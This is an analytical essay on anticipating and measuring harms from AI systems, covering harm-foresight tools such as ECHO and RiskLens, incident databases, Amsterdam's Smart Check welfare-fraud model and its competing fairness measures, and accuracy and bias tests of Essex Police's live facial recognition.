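*ECHO*, first published in December 2025, keeps the matrix and vignettes but replaces AHA!'s kinds of failure with five sources of bias. The training data may leave people out, the system may measure the wrong thing, the model may be too simple, its developers may have tested it on the wrong sample, or an organisation may use it for something it was not designed to do. A user who finds a harm in the matrix can therefore see which decision to reconsider.

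In *ECHO*, the user supplies a field of use, the sources of bias and a list of harms. GPT-4 suggests stakeholders and drafts the vignettes, and people and GPT-4 then choose harms from the list. *ECHO* covered two fields, medical diagnosis and hiring, with five sources of bias and four stakeholders in each, which made 40 vignettes. The vignettes were judged by 251 students from two European universities, mostly in computer science, who had first attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student judged two vignettes and could choose up to two harms for each. A harm went into the matrix of harms if at least half of the answers included it. If no harm reached half, the most frequently chosen one went in.

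One vignette described a program for finding tooth decay that developers had tested only in city clinics with advanced X-ray equipment. It missed cavities in clinics with older machines. Asked about the patient, 56% of students chose worse health and 56% chose a lost opportunity. Asked about the developer, they most often chose extra work (53%). In hiring, students mostly expected applicants to lose opportunities, but when a program was used outside its intended role, 56% expected its developer to lose control.

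The percentages come from only 14 to 19 answers per vignette. *ECHO* also tested, for each stakeholder, whether the choice of harms depended on the source of bias. One of the eight tests gave strong evidence that it did (p = 0.001, for groups of patients). Four more were significant only because the threshold was a lenient 0.10, and three were not significant.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that ECHO helps people foresee more harms than they would unaided. It pooled GPT-4's answers with the students', and nobody could add a harm to the list. Some students chose the violence category for vignettes that contained no violence, so they may have misunderstood the categories. I would treat the matrix as a set of suggestions for experts and affected people to examine, which is close to how *ECHO* presents it.

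### Do people in different positions foresee different harms?

In the tooth-decay example, students expected different harms for patients and developers. Because the same kind of student answered for both, the example doesn't show that patients and developers would themselves foresee different harms. *ECHO* acknowledges that most of its participants were not in the roles they judged.

*Anticipating Impacts* provides more direct evidence, because members of the groups in question wrote its scenarios. It found differences between the groups' scenarios and traced them to each group's role in relation to AI. In the Farsight experiment, participants even disagreed about what counted as a harm. The tool suggested that pupils without a maths-tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants considered this crucial, while others objected that the app could not harm people who didn't have it.

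This is enough reason to invite people in several positions, because adding a participant is a small burden compared with missing a harm. It doesn't show how many harms a team would miss without them.

### Learning from past incidents

A team can look for past accidents that might happen again instead of imagining harms. Public databases collect reports of AI systems that caused harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) counted 1,365 records in one of them, the AI Incident Database. Researchers can also assemble records of harm to a particular group. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 incidents that harmed children or put them at credible risk, recording the harms and how the system had contributed. The maker of a homework chatbot could start from those incidents.

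Incident records can reveal gaps in existing tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared incidents involving AI agents with a test set called InjecAgent, and found that tests consisting only of attacks miss failures that happen without an attacker. But it warns against using these records to estimate how often failures occur, because the databases contain only incidents that became public, and nobody knows how many uses of each system went well.

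The hard part is deciding whether an old incident is relevant to a new product. *RiskLens*, from November 2026, automates a first guess. Its collection contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. GPT-4o describes each of them by eight attributes, including the technology, the field of use and the intended users. The program then scores each pair of product and incident:

*score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)*

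Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share an attribute and 0 if they don't, *s* is the similarity of their descriptions, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program learned the weights, *β*, from pairs that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. Sharing a technology had the largest weight (1.18), followed by sharing a field of use (1.06).

RiskLens gives the user the five highest-scoring incidents, generated scenarios for the new product, suggested remedies, and editable ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that compared only the descriptions suggested a dispute over an image generator's training data.

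GPT-4o compared the two programs' recommendations 246 times and preferred RiskLens's in 212 cases (86.2%). GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings that RiskLens learned from, so some of this agreement may be circular. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, but that rater was one of the paper's authors.

Twenty-one people, mostly graduate students and researchers with experience of AI, also tried RiskLens on a product of their choice. They drew a plan for assessing its risks, used the program and then revised the plan. On average they rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. There was no control group, and only the participants rated their own plans, so an hour spent thinking about risk without RiskLens might have produced the same improvement.

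The participants' criticisms are more useful. The original attributes included a product's intended users but not the vulnerable groups it might affect, and participants asked for these to be added. RiskLens added 13 attributes, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the country's laws. The new version won 91.4% of its comparisons with the simpler program, up from 86.2%, but the judge's criteria had also changed, so the gain is hard to interpret.

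### Do the foreseen harms occur?

A search found no study that checked which of the harms listed by any of these methods occurred once the system was in use. RiskLens came close in one respect, because its developers trained it on records up to October 2024 and tested it on products from the following twenty months. It won 85.3% of comparisons. In GPT-4o's judgement, its recommendations still suited the newer products, but the test did not check whether the harms occurred.

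The nearest check on foresight compares harms with companies' warnings to investors. Companies on US stock markets must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, sorted AI incidents and these warnings into 24 types of risk. Of 1,901 incidents, 44.8% were of a type that a company involved had already disclosed.

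Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news. Randomly shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year would have given 29% for harms to society. *ECHO* also leaves out harms to society, because they are hard to trace to one decision in a system's design.

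Disclosure is a poor measure of foresight. A company may foresee a harm and say nothing because it would cost investors little. It may also add a warning after one accident and get credit for foreseeing the next. The result also depends on how broad the categories are. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 50% of incidents belonged to a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. This fell to 42% when they used seven broad categories instead of 24.

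A company could score 100% on predicting harms by warning of everything, so a fair test of foresight would also count false positives, meaning predicted harms that never occurred. These would be hard to interpret, because a team that foresees a harm may prevent it. Researchers could avoid this problem by having people list harms for a system that others are about to release, and keeping the lists sealed until there is a year or two of monitoring data. Until somebody does this, a long list of harms is evidence of effort and imagination, and the team still has to find out which of the harms are real.

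### From a generated harm to a test

A team has to make a harm specific before it can test for it. The instructions for a brainstorming tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad example and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. The good example includes an error and a group, but it omits a denominator and what happens to the applicants.

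For a program that detects toxic language, Farsight generated a scenario in which personnel departments use the program on job applications and "job applicants might be unfairly rejected". An evaluator could turn this predicted harm into a testable statement in three steps.

The event is a recruiter's decision to reject an applicant, not the program's false flag, which the recruiter may ignore. The group could be applicants whose cover letters describe discrimination they have faced, because the program might mistake an account of abuse for abuse. The denominator is all the applications from this group whose letters contain no toxic language, according to two readers who haven't seen the program's flags. The statement then reads:

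> Of the applicants whose letters describe discrimination they have faced and contain no toxic language, recruiters reject a larger share when they see the program's flags than when they do not.

The second half of the statement gives the baseline. A field test could use 400 invented applications, so that nobody loses a real job, and show the flags for a random half. If recruiters rejected 120 of the 200 applications with flags showing and 100 of the other 200, the rates would be 60% and 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just above zero to about 20 percentage points. The flags would probably be doing harm, but the evaluator would need more applications to estimate how much.

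## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Before trying the model on real applicants, the city decided which harm to measure and how to measure it. It also measured its own caseworkers' errors and consulted people who lived on benefits. The model still failed its trial, and it wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, a difference the city had never checked for. Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*.

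### The earlier scandals

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that the algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. In 2020 a court in The Hague had ruled against SyRI, another national system for finding welfare fraud. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that the ruling was based on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

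Amsterdam's old Fraud Scorecard counted education, neighbourhood, gender and parenthood as risk factors. That alone gave the city a reason to ask how parents would fare under Smart Check. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports found that a model in Rotterdam was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, among others, but these findings came too late to influence Smart Check's design.

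### The harm, the groups and the inputs

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may arrive late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Bodaar says the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

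The city set out to reduce the harm of investigating people without cause. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives a second aim, to stop people from receiving money they weren't entitled to and running up debts. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first look, and the city hoped it would flag fewer people than caseworkers did and be right about more of them. One internal document projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

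A wrong flag is a system error and does not always lead to the harm. Under the city's procedure, one employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation before another investigated it. The fairness tests counted wrong flags, so they could not show how many people had a needless home visit or waited for money.

The city compared groups by characteristics such as sex, age, nationality and country of birth. The model used none of these among its 15 inputs, which included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers also tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how each input affects a score. The system flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

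The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs a university AI laboratory that the city consulted, warned that this could pass old prejudices on to the model. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more fraud among that group's members.

### The Participation Council and Hans de Zwart

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. "Everyone was against it", says Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

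In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It said that around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of fraud, and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

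The developers removed age and other variables but continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. He may be right, but proportionality is not an emotional objection, and removing a few variables did not address it. The city abolished the council in January 2024, saying that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

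Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. He questioned whether a city may use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Later that year he advised the city to end the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown a need that justified the risk.

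### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first model's results for non-Dutch and Dutch applicants on four measures. In the table, TP, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and true negatives. An applicant is "blameless" if their application did not merit investigation.

| Measure | What it asks | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
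|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistical parity** | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | (TP + FP) / all | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| **False positive share** | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | FP / all | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| **False positive rate** | What share of blameless applicants does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| **False discovery rate** | What share of flagged applicants is blameless? | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

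On each measure, a model is fair if the figure is the same for every group. Smart Check treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures: statistical parity (which resembles the formula in New York's hiring audits), the false positive share and the false positive rate. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often mistakes.

The percentages imply these numbers for 1,000 applicants from each group:

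| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Merited investigation** | 597 | 470 |
| of whom the model flagged | 354 | 209 |
| **Blameless** | 403 | 530 |
| of whom the model flagged | 177 | 137 |

The model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people, but it also correctly flagged many more of them, so a smaller share of their flags were mistakes. The reversal comes from the difference in how many people in each group merited investigation. If 500 people in each group had merited it, and the model's error rates within each group had stayed the same, its false discovery rate would have been 43% for non-Dutch applicants and 37% for Dutch ones, in line with the other measures.

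However, city staff decided who merited investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the 597 were blameless, and the actual false discovery rate for that group was higher than 33.33%.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it considered how an investigation without cause affects people and wanted each group to bear the same burden. It rejected the false discovery rate for focusing on the efficiency of the predictions instead of their impact on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also practical, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also have to find out how many of the people it didn't flag were blameless.

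But only blameless people can be investigated without cause, so the false positive rate, which has only blameless people in its denominator, is a better measure of this harm. Suppose the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups. The model would then wrongly flag 150 of the 403 blameless non-Dutch applicants (37%) and 150 of the 530 blameless Dutch ones (28%). It would pass the city's fairness test, although blameless non-Dutch applicants would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

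The same conflict arises whenever a model wrongly flags some people and the groups differ in the proportion of their members who merit investigation. The model can equalise the false positive share or the false positive rate, but not both. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it claims that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A model that made no mistakes would flag 597 non-Dutch and 470 Dutch applicants, closing three of the four gaps and narrowing the gap in statistical parity from 18 percentage points to 13. The trade-off is hard to avoid when a city can't make its model more accurate and can only shift errors from one group to another.

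### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and men 14% more often than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

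The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, a baseline that few organisations collect before introducing such a system. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had merited investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases merited investigation. Counting each of the 60 non-Western cases as 5/6 of a case and each of the other 40 as 5/4 gives that group a weighted total of 50 cases that merited investigation and 50 that did not. Swapping the two weights balances the Western group in the same way. The model is then less likely to treat an input that is common among non-Western applicants as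 a sign that a case merits investigation. If the original difference between the groups was real and not the result of biased labels, reweighting may make the model less accurate.

Reweighting achieved its main purpose, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications to investigate. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process", says de Koning.

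Reweighting did not make the model fair on other measures or for other groups. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The developers had not tried to correct the bias against men, and it remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than non-parents, and reweighting widened that gap too.

De Zwart had warned the city in a letter that reweighting could have unintended consequences. He was thinking of combined groups, such as women with a migration background, whom a model might treat unfairly even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly. The result for parents was a different case of the same problem. When the developers corrected the model for nationality, they left it worse for parents, a group they were not monitoring.

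### The pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, the Algorithm Register April to July, and openresearch.amsterdam April to August. Pulitzer Center reports that officials had planned to start in March.

The journalists found that the bias had changed direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

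Lighthouse Reports finds the increase in investigations easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of benefit recipients. If the first model's rates for Dutch applicants held for 1,000 people, of whom 70 merited investigation, it would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag 240. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this problem by raising the cut-off above 0.56.

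Some of the reversal may have been chance. For example, if half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women (a rate 22% higher), the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, which includes zero. The same relative gap at higher error rates would be stronger evidence, but the pilot was still small for testing whether two groups fared equally.

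The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is fair for a test this size. The performance claim is harder to accept because openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures for it, while Lighthouse Reports worked from the pilot's actual counts.

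Neither side had a good baseline for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, at least at the start. If the caseworkers had stopped screening, any comparison would have to rely on earlier applicants, who may have been different from those in the pilot.

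The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. After publication, a spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children or not". The city had the data to check this and calculated the results for parents when the journalists asked for them, but it had not thought to do so before.

### What the journalists could check

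European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned the totals. This let outsiders examine the system, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with internal city reports.

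The city could not reproduce how it had originally split the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same conclusions. It is also unclear which data set the percentages for the four fairness measures came from. They fit the finding that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often in the first test, but the share of people who merited investigation is closer to that in the training data.

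The totals covered one characteristic at a time, including sex, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits. Nobody can work out from them how the model treated migrant women or single mothers, so De Zwart's warning about combined groups remains untested.

### Stopping the project

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

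De Zwart thinks no technical change could have removed the risk to applicants' rights. He says the city "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and still went ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". One could also object that the tests made a project that should not exist look legitimate. A fairness test measures whether a model's errors fall evenly across groups, not whether the city should be scoring applicants at all. Once the model passes, the result becomes an argument for continuing, as it did for de Koning. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats most groups more equally than the city's staff do.

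This objection is right about the order in which the city made its decisions. Elected council members should have decided whether the city may examine everyone's data to find a small number of bad applications before the developers began, because that is a political question. Instead, they learned of the project in the month set for the pilot's launch. Testing legitimised the project, but the pilot's results also stopped it, which the Participation Council's objections had not done in 2022. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

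Better tests would not satisfy people who reject such systems on principle. Amnesty International wants a ban on government risk profiling and wants public bodies to stop using it now, before any ban (Van Trigt, 2026). The Dutch group Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without using characteristics such as gender.

The main argument against stopping is that the caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the decision "a bit like no decision", because it sent applicants back to a process with its own bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Van der Vliet replies that the Participation Council had always said the existing system was discriminatory.

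Berkers and Chen are right that ending the pilot did not make the process fair. Their argument would have been stronger if the model had been clearly better than the caseworkers. But the model led to more investigations, found problems at about the same rate and may have repeated the caseworkers' bias, so there was little reason to keep using it on real applicants. The city could have run the extra 12 months of testing without risk to applicants, as in its first test, when it reinvestigated applications without any consequences for the people concerned.

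The caseworkers' bias still needed attention. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink described a plan to add random checks to those that staff start when they suspect a problem. Random checks would show how often people in each group have problems with their benefits when no caseworker has picked them out, which the data behind Smart Check could not. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

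Other agencies have the same difficulty. In October 2026, Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026) relayed reports that people with bicultural surnames received more and higher fines in fraud investigations by the UWV, the national agency for unemployment and disability benefits. The UWV replied that the internal analysis behind these reports used data and methods that were not good enough to support any conclusion.

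## Live facial recognition in Essex

Essex Police, the force for a county north-east of London, began regular deployments of live facial recognition in August 2024, but academics did not test its cameras for differences between ethnic groups until February 2025. Amsterdam, by contrast, tried its fraud model on old applications before any new applicant's case depended on it. Essex Police had worried about stopping innocent people, but the clearest disparity in the test was that the cameras were better at recognising Black people who were on the police list.

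### From a camera to a stop

Cameras on a marked van film people in a busy street. Software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs that the force compiles for each deployment. The list includes suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people at risk, and it has averaged about 2,000 faces. The software scores each comparison for similarity and, if the score reaches a set threshold, alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures. Other officers may then approach the person and check their identity. According to Essex Police, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match.

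The threshold in Essex is 55 on a scale from 1 to 100. Suppose a wanted man scores 58 as he walks past, and a stranger who resembles him scores 53. The system would flag only the wanted man. A threshold of 50 would flag both, and a threshold of 60 would flag neither.

Testers use two rates to describe how well such a system works:

*true-positive identification rate = passes that raise a correct alert ÷ all passes by people on the watchlist*

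*false-positive identification rate = passes that raise an alert ÷ all passes by people not on the watchlist*

Police also call these the true recognition rate and the false alert rate. A false alert is a system error, and it leads to harm if officers stop the wrong person. The force can estimate the false alert rate from ordinary deployments, because almost nobody who passes is on the watchlist. It can't calculate the true recognition rate that way, because it doesn't know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure it, researchers have to put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and send the volunteers past the cameras.

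### Borrowed evidence

British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies might discriminate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty when it used facial recognition. The court held that public bodies must make reasonable enquiries about effects they don't yet know of.

Essex Police recorded its enquiries in *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). Jennings, the officer who authorises the system, cites *Gender Shades* and other research for the concern that such software works worst for women and Black people. *Gender Shades* tested programs that guess a person's sex, which is a different task from matching faces. But if a matching program made more false alerts for one group, officers would probably stop more innocent people from that group. The force says in *Live Facial Recognition* that it aims to minimise the chance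 of "stopping innocent people".

The evidence in an earlier version of the assessment was weak. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment* reported in 2025 that the force had promised a threshold of at least 0.6 (also written as 60), because false alerts were supposedly equally common in all groups at that level. The figure came from a 2023 test of NEC's software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Essex uses software from Corsight, whose scores use a different scale. The force also didn't keep to the threshold and has used 55 in every deployment.

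The assessment also relied on figures from Corsight. The current version gives false match rates that it attributes to a 2022 test by NIST: 0.11% for Black women, 0.10% for white men, 0.07% for Black men and 0.05% for white women. Corsight subtracted the lowest rate from the highest and called the result, 0.06 percentage points, a "bias differential", supposedly the smallest of any software in the test. The difference between two very small rates is always very small, and the rate for Black women is still more than double the rate for white women. Computer Weekly found nothing in NIST's published data to support Corsight's figure. By NIST's own measure, which compares more groups, the worst-affected group had 113 times as many false matches as the least affected.

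Those rates are for comparing one photograph with one other, as at an airport gate. A police camera compares each face with a whole watchlist. If every comparison had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, checking one face against a watchlist of 2,000 would produce at least one false match 86% of the time (1 − 0.999^2000). Essex must therefore run its software at much stricter settings, where the differences between groups may not be the same.

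A second American test, by the Department of Homeland Security, found recognition rates above 99% for all skin tones. But it measured only correct identifications, so it couldn't show whether innocent people from some groups faced more false alerts. Jennings also describes a trial in July 2024, in which police officers of different ages and ethnicities walked past the cameras without triggering a false alert at a threshold of 45. He doesn't say how many officers took part, so the lack of false alerts means little. In January 2025 the force acknowledged that it had not carried out or commissioned any formal testing of its own.

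### Two tests, 89% and 51%

Two teams have since tested Corsight's software. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on footage from the NEC test. In the summer of 2022, 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets had each walked past cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times for that test.

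Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested Essex Police's live facial recognition using the force's own equipment. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the team sent 188 actors past working police vans in Chelmsford.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge study |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 401 | 188 |
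| **Place** | London and Cardiff | Chelmsford |
| **Date of filming** | July and August 2022 | February 2025 |
| **Method** | Software run on recordings | Live police cameras |
| **Threshold** | 55 | 55 |
| **Recognition rate** | 89.3% | 50.7% |

The Cambridge rate comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. If 20 wanted people walked past the cameras, the system would find about 18 of them at the laboratory's rate and 10 at the Cambridge rate.

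The threshold can't explain the gap, because it was the same in both tests. The size of the watchlist is also an unlikely explanation, because the laboratory's list of about 180,000 faces should have made recognition slightly harder, if it had any effect.

The footage and the conditions are the most likely causes of the gap in recognition rates. The laboratory's volunteers walked past in bright sunshine, and the police had photographed them for the watchlist on the same day. They were told to walk normally but not to look down at their phones. Even so, the recognition rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The Chelmsford actors faced different cameras in February, when weaker light and winter clothing could have lowered the rate. Nobody has shown how much of the gap these differences explain.

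A deployment in Southend in October 2024 also suggests that the live system misses many people. The system produced five alerts, one of them false. When the force ran the footage again at a threshold of 40, the software found four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, so the live system may have caught only four out of eight. Eight people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is closer to Cambridge's than to the laboratory's.

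The Cambridge figure is the better guide to how many wanted people the police will find in Essex. The laboratory's test is more useful for comparing suppliers, because the laboratory can run their software on identical footage. In December 2025 the Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent body that advises public services in Essex, suggested that the force bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. In its published account, the force says only that conditions affect performance.

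### One false alert in 5,700

With 180,000 faces on the watchlist, the laboratory's volunteers triggered seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 passes, a rate of 0.17%. A passer-by has fewer people to be mistaken for when the list is shorter, so the laboratory assumed the false alert rate would fall in proportion to the list's size. It divided the rate by ten for a watchlist of 18,000, which gave one false alert in 5,700 passes. For the 2,000 faces typical of Essex, the same method gives about one in 51,000.

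Essex Police overlooks this distinction on its website, where it equates a false alert rate of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000. The first figure is for the watchlist of 180,000 and the second is for one of 1,800.

All these rates are based on only three people. The laboratory's averages imply that one Black woman triggered false alerts on five of her ten walks, while a Black man and an Asian man triggered one each. The risk is therefore concentrated on people who resemble someone on the list. A woman who looks like a suspect and shops on the same high street every Saturday could be stopped repeatedly, even if the average rate is very low.

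### Is a correct match a harm?

The significant disparity in the Cambridge test was in correct identifications. According to Jennings's summary, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the cameras, the system would recognise about ten more Black people than white people. It also recognised men more often than women.

The laboratory found a smaller difference, with recognition rates of 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for white volunteers. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 percentage points, so the rates may still differ. Black men had the highest rate of any group (94%) and white men the lowest (86%). Some of the difference may have come from the conditions, because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best recognition rate.

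Because of this disparity, a Black suspect on the watchlist who walks past the cameras is more likely to face arrest than a white suspect on the same list, though passers-by who aren't on the list are unaffected. Bland told Wilding and Booth that the disparity "warrants further investigation". Even if nobody has a right to escape arrest and each of these arrests is justified, the treatment is unequal, because two people wanted for the same offence should have the same chance of being caught. A force that catches more Black suspects will also record more Black offenders, and members of the Data Ethics Committee raised the concern that bias could distort crime statistics in this way.

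Recognition benefits a missing person at risk. If the disparity applies to missing people too, a missing white woman is less likely to be found than a missing Black man. The lower recognition rate for white people would then disadvantage white missing people, even though it helps white suspects avoid detection. Victims also lose out when the cameras miss their attackers. To show who was harmed, an evaluator would have to report results for suspects and missing people separately.

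The effect on a community also depends on who is on the watchlist and where the vans go. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes the point that police can affect marginalised communities unequally by where they choose to use the technology, even if the software is unbiased. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that the Metropolitan Police use it disproportionately against Black people. Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't easily check for a similar disparity.

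The force analysed its past deployments and found no disparity in what happened after an alert. This is useful evidence about how officers behave, but it can't show whether the software favours some suspects, because the analysis leaves out everyone on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. The force told the ethics committee that it could not identify these people.

### Four out of six

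False alerts were rare in the Cambridge test, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was one quarter Black. Suppose that the mistakes were independent and equally likely to fall on any participant. The chance that at least four of the six would be Black is then:

*15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.038*

That is about 4%, which fits the Cambridge report's remark that the result was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". But six cases are weak evidence. If only three of the six had been Black, the chance of a result at least that uneven would have been 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the Black share of misidentified people is 22% to 96%, which just includes 25%, the share that would indicate no disparity.

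The assumption of independence may also be wrong, for example if two actors resembled the same photograph. A watchlist with many Black faces would also give Black passers-by more chances of a false match, even if the software had the same error rate per comparison for everyone.

False alerts at the force's threshold were too rare for either study to rule a disparity in or out, but the laboratory's results make a real one more likely. At a threshold of 55, two of the three people with false alerts in its study were Black. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences between groups were statistically significant, with Black women worst affected. Jennings's summary of the Cambridge findings on incorrect identification, that "disparity doesn't exist", does not reflect this uncertainty, and neither does the force's public statement that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false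 identification.

### What the threshold changes

The laboratory published its results at several thresholds. The false alert rates below are for the full watchlist of 180,000, so in Essex they would be roughly 90 times lower:

| Threshold | Black people recognised | White people recognised | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **45** | 96% | 92% | 1.20% | 5.02% |
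| **50** | 93% | 90% | 0.52% | 2.67% |
| **55** | 91% | 88% | 0.17% | 0.83% |
| **60** | 88% | 85% | 0.05% | 0.33% |
| **63** | 84% | 81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

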